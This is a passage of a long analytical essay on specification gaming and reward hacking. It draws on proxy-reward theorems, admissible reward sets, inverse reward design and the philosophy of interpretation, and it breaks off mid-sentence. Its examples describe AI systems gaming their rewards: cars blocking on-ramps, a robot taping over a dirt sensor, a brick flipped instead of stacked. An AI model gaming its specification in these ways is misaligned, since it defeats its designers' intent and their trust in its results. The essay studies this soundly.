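One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

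This definition explains well why proxies fail in cases the designer never considered. The base policy rarely or never reaches those cases, so the proxy can take any value there and still satisfy the first condition. But the true reward is a function on every state and action, so it must have values there too. If the designer had only ordinary driving in mind, those values can't come from the behaviour she imagined. For blocked ramps we can easily supply them from her purpose, since somebody who wants traffic to flow doesn't want a queue that never moves.

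Laidlaw and colleagues describe the true reward in their experiments as "underlying the system designer's intent", but they (or the earlier researchers whose environments they use) had to choose it. In one environment, the policy sets the level of restrictions during a simulated pandemic. The true reward penalizes certain decisions for their political consequences, and the proxy does not. Measured by the true reward, the policy trained on the proxy did far worse than the base policy. An official who had asked for the best advice regardless of politics might say that the proxy was the right reward.

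Another experiment trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. A small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. In the other environments, the researchers also trained a policy directly on the true reward for comparison. They skipped this for the language model because they had found that the large reward model "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". They must have judged this by some further standard, so the "true" reward in that experiment was itself a proxy, though a better one than the small model.

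### What a clean attic is worth

Skalse and colleagues also give a small example. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are $[1,1,1]$. A designer who uses the proxy $[1,1,0]$, which rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, has simplified the task safely. The proxy $[1,0,0]$ is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

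Now let the true reward be $[a,1,1]$, where $a$ is the unknown worth of a clean attic, and keep the proxy $[1,0,0]$. Assume for the moment that the robot's policies are deterministic, so that it either cleans a room or doesn't. The proxy ranks every plan that includes the attic above every plan that leaves it out, so the pair is hackable if some plan with the attic is worth less under the true reward than some plan without it. The least valuable plan with the attic is to clean only the attic, which is worth $a$, and the most valuable plan without it is to clean the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth 2. The pair is therefore hackable exactly when $a < 2$.

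If the robot can randomise, the theorem applies and no value of $a$ is high enough. For example, with $a = 10$, cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 5. Cleaning the attic 40 percent of the time and the other rooms every time has a proxy value of 0.4 and a true value of 6, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Suppose a householder wrote the proxy after noticing that the attic was filthy, and never considered how much the attic mattered compared with the other two rooms. The robot has enough battery to clean either the attic or both of the other rooms, and it cleans the attic. That was the less valuable job if $a$ is 1.5 and the more valuable one if $a$ is 2.5. What determines which value $a$ has?

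Her reasons might determine the attic's value. If a guest is arriving tonight to sleep there, its value is well above 2, though perhaps no exact number is right. If she thinks of it as one more room to keep tidy, its value is about 1. But she may have no reason that bears on the comparison. We could then make her choose, and fit a value of $a$ to her answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to this method, which developers use to align AI systems with human preferences. People have to pick one of two options and can't answer that they are unable to compare them. According to the paper, this can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. If the householder picks the attic on Monday and the other rooms on Friday, a statistician may treat her answers as noisy readings of a fixed $a$, but a person for whom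 there was no such number could give the same answers.

Even if she prefers neither option, $a$ may not be exactly 2. We can test this by adding something small, such as a swept hallway, to the offer of the attic. If the attic and the other two rooms were worth exactly the same to her, she should now prefer the attic with the hallway. If she still has no preference, the two options weren't equal. They are closer to what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", which means that they matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

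### A set of admissible rewards

We can drop the assumption that there is one true reward without giving up the mathematics. Call a reward function admissible if it is consistent with everything that fixes the designer's intention, including her purpose, her reasons and the shared meaning of her words. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all admissible rewards. Let $\pi$ be the behaviour under accusation, which scored well by the proxy, and let $\pi_0$ be the behaviour we compare it with. A reward $R$ condemns $\pi$ if $J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_0)$. Then there are three possible verdicts:

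- The system gamed its specification if every reward in $\mathcal{A}$ condemns $\pi$.
- It did not game its specification if no reward in $\mathcal{A}$ condemns $\pi$.
- It is indeterminate whether it did if some rewards in $\mathcal{A}$ condemn $\pi$ and others don't.

Each admissible reward is one way of making the designer's aim precise, like one of the sharp rectangles that would fit Wittgenstein's blurred picture. The test adapts supervaluation, a philosophical method that counts a vague statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

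Whether the robot gamed the task depends on whether cleaning the attic is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. If a guest is coming, every admissible $a$ is above 2 and the robot did nothing wrong. If the attic is just one more room to keep tidy, every admissible $a$ is near 1 and the charge is true. If the householder's purposes allow anything from 1 to 4, it is indeterminate whether the robot gamed the task, and questioning her further won't settle it. But if the robot had put tape over the attic's dirt sensor and cleaned nothing, its work would be worth 0 for every value of $a$, so it would have gamed the task even though the attic's worth was unsettled.

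When the verdict is indeterminate, this method still counts the statement "either the robot gamed the task or it didn't" as true, because it holds for every value of $a$. Yet neither half of the statement is true. Some philosophers consider this a serious defect in supervaluation. It seems tolerable for accusations of gaming, since it means only that each way of settling the householder's priorities would give an answer.

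The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that any two admissible rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent rank some pair of stochastic policies in opposite orders. So if a designer's intention leaves open any difference in ranking, some comparison between possible behaviours is indeterminate. That comparison may involve only strange mixtures of policies that no system will follow, so the theorem doesn't make any particular accusation doubtful.

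The verdict also depends on $\pi_0$. Cleaning the attic is never worse than doing nothing, but it is always worse than cleaning all three rooms, which the battery didn't allow. The base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is one sensible choice, because it represents what the designer expected. But a designer can hope for more than she expects, and then the choice of $\pi_0$ may itself be unsettled.

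Several published works come close to this construction. The nearest in form is Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider the set $\mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}$ of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}} J(\pi, R)$$

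However, they assume that one member of the set is the true reward and that nobody knows which. Their set represents what the trainer doesn't know, whereas $\mathcal{A}$ represents what the designer's intention does not determine.

Correlation would also be far too weak a test of admissibility. Liu and colleagues point out that it places no constraint on states and actions that the reference policy never visits, so an adversary can make the reward there as low as it likes. The reward there could also be arbitrarily high. If the reference policy never blocks an on-ramp, the set contains some rewards that penalise blocking one and others that favour it, and every wholly new kind of behaviour would count as indeterminate. The same problem arises with "quack", the rule that agrees with "stack" on every outcome Popov's team had considered but counts a flipped brick as a success. The designer's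 reasons have to narrow the set. If the designer wants traffic to flow, for example, those reasons exclude rewards that favour a stationary queue.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply theories of vagueness to the specification of AI systems. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where an agent has yet to learn what the standard is, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists. They think research on learning human preferences assumes normative uncertainty. That assumption fits naturally with epistemicism, the view that every vague word has a sharp boundary even if we can't find it. An epistemicist about the attic would reject the third verdict and hold that $a$ has an exact value. That position is coherent, but it is hard to see what fact about the householder could make the value 1.9 and not 2.1.

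Dobbe and colleagues focus mainly on systems that affect many people with conflicting interests, and they recommend deliberation among those people instead of a set of rewards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* is mathematically closer, because it represents one person's incomplete preferences with several utility functions. The three-way test for gaming borrows from all of this work but isn't an established definition.

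A set of admissible rewards itself has vague edges. If the householder's purposes allow a value of 4, they presumably allow 4.01, and nobody could say exactly where the range ends. This matters only when an edge is close to a value at which the verdict changes. If the verdict changes at 2, it makes no difference whether the range ends at 4 or 4.5, but a range that ends somewhere around 2 would leave us unsure whether the charge is true or indeterminate.

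### The case for stipulating

Researchers can reasonably reply that they never meant to describe anybody's mind. On this defence, a true reward is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics. The theorems are conditional on a certain function being the standard, so they hold whether or not any designer has such a function.

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem supports this defence. It covers any policy that visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde{\Delta}$ its improvement in proxy reward, both in units of the standard deviations above. Then

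$$\Delta \ge \frac{\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved away from the base policy's. The further it moves, the more the formula subtracts from the improvement in proxy reward. If training can push the right side above zero, the true reward must have risen as well. This holds for every $R$ with the stated correlation, so a designer can rely on it without believing that one of those functions is uniquely hers. But it doesn't cover a policy that does something the base policy never does, and the most disputed accusations are often about behaviour of that kind.

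Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* further supports the defence by working out how much a critic of proxies has to assume. In Neth's model, several features of the world matter, resources are limited, and a proxy measures only some of the features. Maximising the proxy eventually drives the unmeasured features to their lowest possible levels. This makes things worse than they are now if some unmeasured feature is currently above its minimum and every attainable state in which it reaches that minimum is worse than the present one. Neth calls this condition Actual Balance. It requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not exact quantities of value, and the ranking may be incomplete.

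In one of Neth's examples, states have two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neth takes the true value to be $x + y$, but the proxy measures only happiness. Neither feature can go below 0, and the attainable states satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so maximising the proxy leads to about $(4.25, 0)$. This lowers the true value from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting state is $(3,3)$, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the starting state is $(2,2)$.

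Suppose nobody has settled how much beauty counts, so that the true value is $x + wy$ and any weight $w$ from 0.5 to 2 is admissible. Starting from $(3,3)$, the result is worse for every weight above about 0.42, so the complaint is true for every admissible weight. Starting from $(2,2)$, the result is worse only for weights above about 1.12, so the complaint is true for some admissible weights and false for others. A researcher who stipulates $w = 1$ gets the right verdict in the first case, but in the second concludes that the complaint is false when the question is unsettled.

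Stipulating a true reward is harmless when the aim is to prove a theorem or compare training methods. But accusing a particular system of specification gaming also requires that the stipulated function, or every admissible one, matches the standard the system's designer had set.

### Rewards that describe nobody's wishes

A more radical objection is that a reward function need not describe what anyone wants. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a loss function, which plays much the same role in training as a reward, doesn't have to robustly or directly reflect what its designer wants. On this view, such signals shape the system's internal workings, and designers should choose them for their effects.

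In the Lego project, the arm earned an eighth as much for bringing its fingers close to the brick as for a finished stack, but nobody on Popov's team can have thought that eight approaches were as good as a stack. It would be a mistake to read the smaller reward as a statement of what the team valued, even an inaccurate one.

This is a strong objection to treating every training reward as a failed attempt to write down the true one. It also makes it less clear that an arm collecting such a reward has satisfied a specification the way a program does when it passes a set of tests. But it doesn't affect the charge of shortfall. The team wanted an arm that stacks bricks, however it chose its training signal, and we can still ask whether the arm does that.

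In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also observe that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. On their account, an accurate reward would express only the goals. Whether it would reward the Lego arm for grasping depends on the team's reasons, which can't be read from any formula.

The objection also applies to the true reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the assumption that human preferences are the basis of alignment and that a utility or reward function can represent them. Even definite preferences can fail to fit a reward function. Skalse and colleagues give an example that shows this, though they use it for another purpose. A robot starts in one of two rooms at random and at each step chooses which room to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always go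 to the first room, always go to the second, stay put, or keep switching. There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, but a reward that depends only on the current room and the chosen action can produce only 12 of them.

Suppose a designer wants the robot to favour neither room, and so ranks both staying put and switching above both of the "always" policies. With the discount factor of 0.5 that Skalse and colleagues use, every such reward satisfies

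$$J(\text{always first}) + J(\text{always second}) = \tfrac{3}{2}\,J(\text{stay}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\text{switch})$$

If staying and switching were both better than either of the other two, the right side would be larger than the left. So no reward of this kind expresses her preference. Her intention is still determinate on this point, and a robot that always went to the first room would clearly go against it. The lack of a true reward therefore doesn't show that she had no definite intention.

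A true reward can also include too much. Skalse and colleagues distinguish a reward that specifies a narrow task from one that encodes a person's broad values, and they say that if we treat the first as a proxy for the second, the pair will invariably be hackable. This is a useful warning about safety, but if we used it as a test of gaming, nearly every system would fail, because people dislike many things unrelated to the task they set. A reward that encoded everything the hobbyist cares about would be lower if her figure walked like her former boss. A reward is admissible for judging whether the figure gamed its task only if that walk can receive full marks.

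## Inferring what the designer wanted from rewards and behaviour

A designer may have definite wishes that she never writes down, which others must infer from the reward she wrote and from her behaviour. Machine-learning researchers have studied both kinds of inference. In each case the evidence fits several incompatible wishes, so we need a further argument to show whether the designer had one of them in particular.

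### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice builds a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot is then used in a place that also has lava, which she had not considered when writing the reward.

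Alice's reward doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava. But on Alice's map, a reward that penalised lava would have led to the same driving. A robot that knows this should not infer anything about lava from the missing penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. A listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and the robot should similarly consider the setting Alice was writing for.

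In the model, the reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts features of the route, such as squares of each terrain, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Let $w^*$ be the weights Alice wants, $\tilde{w}$ the weights she wrote and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

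$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ describes how the robot drives when it follows the written reward, so the expectation is how well that driving does by Alice's real standard. The number $\beta$ represents her skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that she wants some particular weights $w$:

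$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the probability the robot assigns to $w$ before it is given the reward. $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count in training, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the exponential term over every reward Alice could have written.

Say that in training the robot crosses 8 squares of dirt and 2 of grass on average. Leaving out the target, we get

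$$w^{\top}\tilde{\phi} = 8\,w_{\text{dirt}} + 2\,w_{\text{grass}} + 0 \cdot w_{\text{lava}}$$

The lava weight doesn't affect this sum. It doesn't affect $\tilde{Z}(w)$ either, because no reward could make the robot cross lava on a map that has none. So if the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about the lava weight don't change.

The robot avoids the lava only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make it cautious. It draws a sample of possible weights from its updated beliefs and plans for the worst of them. Some of these weights make lava terrible, so the robot drives around it. In their simulations, this robot ran into lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. The researchers acknowledge that the same caution would make it avoid a giant pot of gold.

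### Lava and moss

The model assumes that a weight already exists and that the robot doesn't know it. This is reasonable for lava. Alice wants the robot to arrive, and lava would melt it before it did, so crossing lava is contrary to her intention even if her purpose fixes no exact penalty. But the formula doesn't include this reasoning, which depends on knowing what lava does to robots and what Alice wants this one for.

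Suppose the robot meets moss instead of lava, and Alice penalised grass both because tyres mark a lawn and because grass slows the wheels. Moss also shows marks but doesn't slow the wheels. Alice has never weighed the two reasons against each other, and nothing else about her settles how much marks matter on their own. The calculation again leaves the prior unchanged and the robot's belief spread over many possible weights. That spread suits the lava, because there was a fact about what Alice wanted that the robot didn't know. For the moss, a whole range of weights may be admissible, and none of them is the weight she had in mind.

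Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its uncertainty to choose questions for the designer. Asking about both lava and moss is sensible engineering, because the robot needs an instruction for each. But Alice's answer about lava would clarify what she already wanted, while her answer about moss would be a new decision.

### One behaviour, many wishes

The model also assumes that Alice is trying to get what she wants, since $\beta$ is positive. If we reverse the signs of $\beta$ and every weight in $w$, the two changes cancel and the probability of her writing that reward stays the same. The written reward therefore gives us no reason to favour a competent Alice who wants the robot at the target over a reliably incompetent one who wants it kept away.

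Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which expresses what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her policy. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, cannot rule out any reward function, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

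Three compatible pairs are easy to construct. Let $R_\pi(s,a)$ be 1 if she takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_g$ be the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

- The rational pair is $(p_g, R_\pi)$. She wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- The anti-rational pair is $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, where $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest reward. She wants to do anything except what she does, and she always fails.
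- The indifferent pair is $(p_\pi, 0)$, where $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ for any reward. She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway.

Popov's team wrote a reward meant to get bricks stacked and later listed the flipped brick as a failure. On the anti-rational reading, the team wanted upside-down bricks but failed every time it tried to ask for them or to approve of one.

Simplicity gives little reason to reject the three odd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward produces $\pi$, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each odd pair is $\pi$ with a few lines of code added, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

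A sensible account of a real person has to contain more. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how strong such effects are and which of the resulting choices are mistakes. They also point out that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about what is rational when someone argues with them. From this they conjecture that the sensible pair contains information that isn't in $\pi$, and so is more complex than the odd ones.

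A preference for simplicity would fail even if the conjecture were false. Reversing the signs of the sensible planner and the sensible reward takes only a few extra characters of code, so the account in which the person wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the right one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Someone could invent a programming language that gives the sensible pair a very short name and everything else a long one, but only if they already knew the sensible pair.

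Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and they need not be moral. The observer uses them to sort a person's actions into successes and mistakes. An accusation of specification gaming always relies on some sorting of this kind. The accuser treats the faulty grasping reward as a mistake by Popov's team and the complaint about the flip as a correct expression of what the team wanted. The team did both, and a record of its behaviour doesn't show that either was a mistake.

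### What more data can settle

Earlier research had assumed that the planner was known. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's inverse reinforcement learning, from 2000, infers a reward from demonstrations by someone who acts more or less optimally. That problem has many solutions too, but they are less wild. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "potential" $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. The rewards

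$$r(s,a) \quad \text{and} \quad r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

lead to the same behaviour, where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential works like a deposit that the agent receives on entering a state and pays back on leaving.

Watching the same person in more than one environment can make this ambiguity matter less. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward learned from multiple environments carries over to new ones, even if the data don't identify it completely, provided the same actions have sufficiently different effects in each environment (technically, the transition matrices must be linearly independent). Rewards are harder to infer in games. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's fixed strategy. If the number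 of actions open to the player, minus one, is smaller than the number of unknown weights in the reward, even unlimited data can't recover those weights. The paper therefore aims for a reward that produces approximately the same strategic behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to an agent's beliefs about the world. It examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given every set of beliefs that fits the agent's past behaviour.

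None of this helps when the planner is unknown, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain however many environments are used. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind them. The network came close to the best possible score on an existing test with flawed demonstrators. The labels take the place of normative assumptions, but in a disputed case of gaming nobody has a label, because the dispute is about what the designer wanted. Labels from other people would help only if this designer's behaviour is related to her wishes in the same way as theirs.

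Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give a precise case in which two different minds produce identical behaviour. A user chooses repeatedly among options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. One kind of user misperceives the results, seeing a real success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds at rate $\mu$ then seems to succeed at rate

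$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

If a user overlooks half of all successes and never imagines one, an option that works 80 percent of the time looks like one that works 40 percent of the time. The user will therefore choose with the same probabilities as someone who judges successes accurately and whose option does work 40 percent of the time. Anyone who sees only the choices can only guess which kind of user made them.

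Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes tell a clear-sighted user from a biased one by forcing an option to fail many times in a row. The clear-sighted user abandons the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. But the observer can't use this test to identify a user who only overlooks successes, because that user recognizes the forced failures just as a clear-sighted user does.

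Yet the person who overlooks half the successes perceives something different from the person who overlooks none, even if their choices never show it. So when someone's behaviour fits two accounts of them, one of those accounts may still be correct.

### From missing evidence to missing facts

To get from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to the conclusion that designers have no determinate wishes, someone would have to argue like this:

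1. Everything the designer does, or would do, fits several incompatible wishes.
2. Only what she does, or would do, could make one of these her actual wish.
3. So there is no fact about which of them is her wish.

The theorem supports the first step. Without the second step, it follows only that the designer's behaviour doesn't fully determine what she wanted, and other facts about her may do so.

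In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe another Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if Bob has the other two tens. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confident manner that he holds the tens. The call fits both explanations, though they give her opposite aims and involve different reasoning. In the first, she calculates odds from the cards and calls if she expects to win, while in the second she studies Bob and calls if she expects to lose. Her reasoning could therefore reveal her aim, provided we can tell which of her brain states is about the cards and which is about Bob.

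The philosopher W. V. O. Quine defended something like the second premise for language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. The linguist can't settle the matter by pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the words translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

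Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that evidence underdetermines every theory, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem. Once we choose a complete theory of the physical world, it settles the facts about trees, but rival translations still fit it. Quine thought that if the physical facts don't settle a question, the question has no answer. He also thought that the physical facts relevant to meaning are people's dispositions to speak and respond. On these assumptions, the meaning of "gavagai" is indeterminate, and so is the meaning of anyone else's words.

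The rabbit example undermines accusations of gaming less than it appears to. Suppose "brick", as Popov's team used it, refers to undetached brick parts, and we adjust "stacked on" to match. Then "the brick is stacked" is true in exactly the same situations as before, and flipping the brick still doesn't make it true. Quine also argued that rival translations can disagree about whether whole sentences are true, and that would affect accusations.

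His student Donald Davidson gave an example of this. If someone keeps calling emeralds blue, we can suppose that she means green by "blue", or that she means blue and is wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought either was acceptable if we applied it consistently, and compared the choice to one between Fahrenheit and centigrade. On his view, rival interpretations don't threaten the facts about meaning, just as rival scales don't threaten the facts about temperature. The comparison is less reassuring for designers. Suppose the hobbyist had once called a film of someone moving on their hands "walking". She may have been using the word broadly or speaking carelessly. Unlike the choice of temperature scale, which never affects whether the water boiled, the choice between these interpretations could affect whether her figure did what she asked.

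Other philosophers reject Quine's assumption that only behaviour is relevant to what people mean. According to Gregory's *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, John Searle took the indeterminacy thesis to show that the behaviourism behind it is absurd. He argued that people know whether they mean rabbits or rabbit parts, so if behaviour can't capture the difference, meaning must involve more than behaviour. Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock likewise object that Quine's view denies speakers' special authority about what they mean. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, accepts the indeterminacy. He thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that other people can predict by attributing them, so when two attributions work equally well for prediction, no deeper fact decides between them.

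Searle's reply seems right about rabbits, and it is enough to block the argument that the theorem implies indeterminacy. A designer's reasons for wanting something are facts about her, even if a perverse account of her would predict the same actions. But the reply doesn't show that she has an answer for every case. Alice can know that she meant her robot to keep off the grass and still find, when she introspects, that she has no view about whether it should keep off moss.

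### Perverse interpretations and natural properties

David Lewis also rejected Quine's conclusion, without appealing to introspection. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* describes Lewis's task as determining the beliefs and desires of an ordinary man called Karl without direct access to his mental life. Lewis allowed himself every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his brain.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis showed that fitting Karl's beliefs and desires to his behaviour isn't enough to determine them. He represents an interpretation of Karl by two functions, one giving the probability Karl assigns to each possible world and the other giving the value he places on it. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence Karl receives, what he does is the best choice according to those probabilities and values. If Karl would receive the same evidence and behave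 in the same way in two worlds, we can swap their probabilities and values, and the interpretation will fit as well as before. Repeated swaps can lead to an interpretation in which Karl longs for everything he never observes to be horrendously nasty.

This result resembles the one Armstrong and Mindermann reached decades later. Lewis held that an interpretation must also be charitable, giving Karl attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived his life, and that it should favour natural properties, which mark real similarities between things, over artificially assembled ones. So Karl wants a long life, rather than a long life if he wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was. Lewis answered the puzzle about quus in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann describe normative assumptions as something an observer has to add, whereas Lewis thought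 charity and naturalness were part of what makes it true that Karl wants a long life.

If Lewis is right, the lava case has an answer that the formula missed. Wanting the robot intact everywhere except on lava would be artificial, and Alice would have no reason for it, so that isn't what she wants. His view leaves the moss case open, because protecting surfaces and saving time are both natural things to want. If two radically different interpretations met all his constraints, Lewis would conclude that he had overlooked a constraint. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted milder indeterminacy, and thought that "gavagai" could be interpreted either way in a good grammar.

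One objection is that Lewis's theory depends on a basic division between natural and unnatural properties that nobody has explained. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes to rebuild several of Lewis's theories, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties. The theory is also hard to apply to what designers ask for. If a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of basic physics, then "stacked" is very unnatural and "helpful" is much more so. It is hard to believe that anyone could compare two readings of "helpful" in this way, or that the comparison would settle what a designer meant.

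People also sometimes want artificial things. A benchmark author may want a program that uses only eleven permitted operations, just to make the task difficult. Lewis can accommodate this because naturalness is only one consideration. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that he added it in the early 1980s to the older requirement of fit. The author's list of operations is strong evidence that they want something artificial. But when the evidence is weaker, we would need to know how much fit to give up for a given gain in naturalness, and two careful interpreters might answer differently. Scholars also disagree about what Lewis meant. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* offers four arguments against the orthodox interpretation.

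### Natural abstractions

Some alignment researchers have a related hope, that machines will learn concepts similar to ours. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in 2021, starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. A Lego brick contains a huge number of atoms, but its effects on the rest of the room depend mainly on a few facts, such as its position, shape and weight. The hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, will come to summarise the world in roughly the same way. A capable system would then probably have a concept of a stack close to ours, and extend a designer's examples much as she would.

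Lewis's claim is about what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. Wentworth's is a prediction about learning, which experiments could count against. If the prediction is true, a system has a better chance of finding out what a designer wanted, but her wish may still have been indeterminate, or may not have matched the concept the system found most natural.

Proxies are another difficulty because they can be at least as natural as the goals they stand for. The score in CoastRunners is a single number, whereas sailing a good race is complicated and matters only to people who care about racing. "What this reviewer will approve" may be as easy to learn as "what this user needs". A learner that favours natural concepts could therefore settle on a proxy that fits all the designer's examples.

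The hypothesis is more plausible for bricks than for fair summaries or a suitable tone of voice, which depend on human interests that another kind of mind might not share. Even where people and machines share a concept, they may also share its vague boundaries. A machine with exactly the hobbyist's concept of walking could tell no better than she can whether a figure crossing the screen on its hands was walking.

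## Reconstructing intent from texts and shared practice: the Erdős problems

Mathematicians define their terms more carefully than most people who set tasks, so their intentions should be easier to determine. The problems of Paul Erdős are a good test because nobody can ask him what he meant. As Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, he posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize, before he died in 1996. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Where Erdős had been ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version.

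An AI system that works from this list receives Bloom's wording as its specification. That wording may differ from what Erdős meant because Erdős made a slip or because Bloom changed something, and the system may also misread it. In any of these cases, the system can produce a valid proof of something other than what Erdős meant to ask.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often this happens. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that reads proofs in ordinary language, and 212 answers passed it. Human mathematicians judged 137 of these fundamentally flawed, 63 technically correct and 12 ambiguous. Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the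 problem Erdős had intended, which is about a fifth of them and 6.5 percent of the 200 answers that received a definite verdict.

The other 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, and often of something trivial. Feng and colleagues trace some of them to omissions or copying errors, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Most of the time, though, the cause was that nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site sets out, so it chose a different standard meaning for a technical term. One such term is "convolution", a way of combining two functions $f$ and $g$, which can mean either

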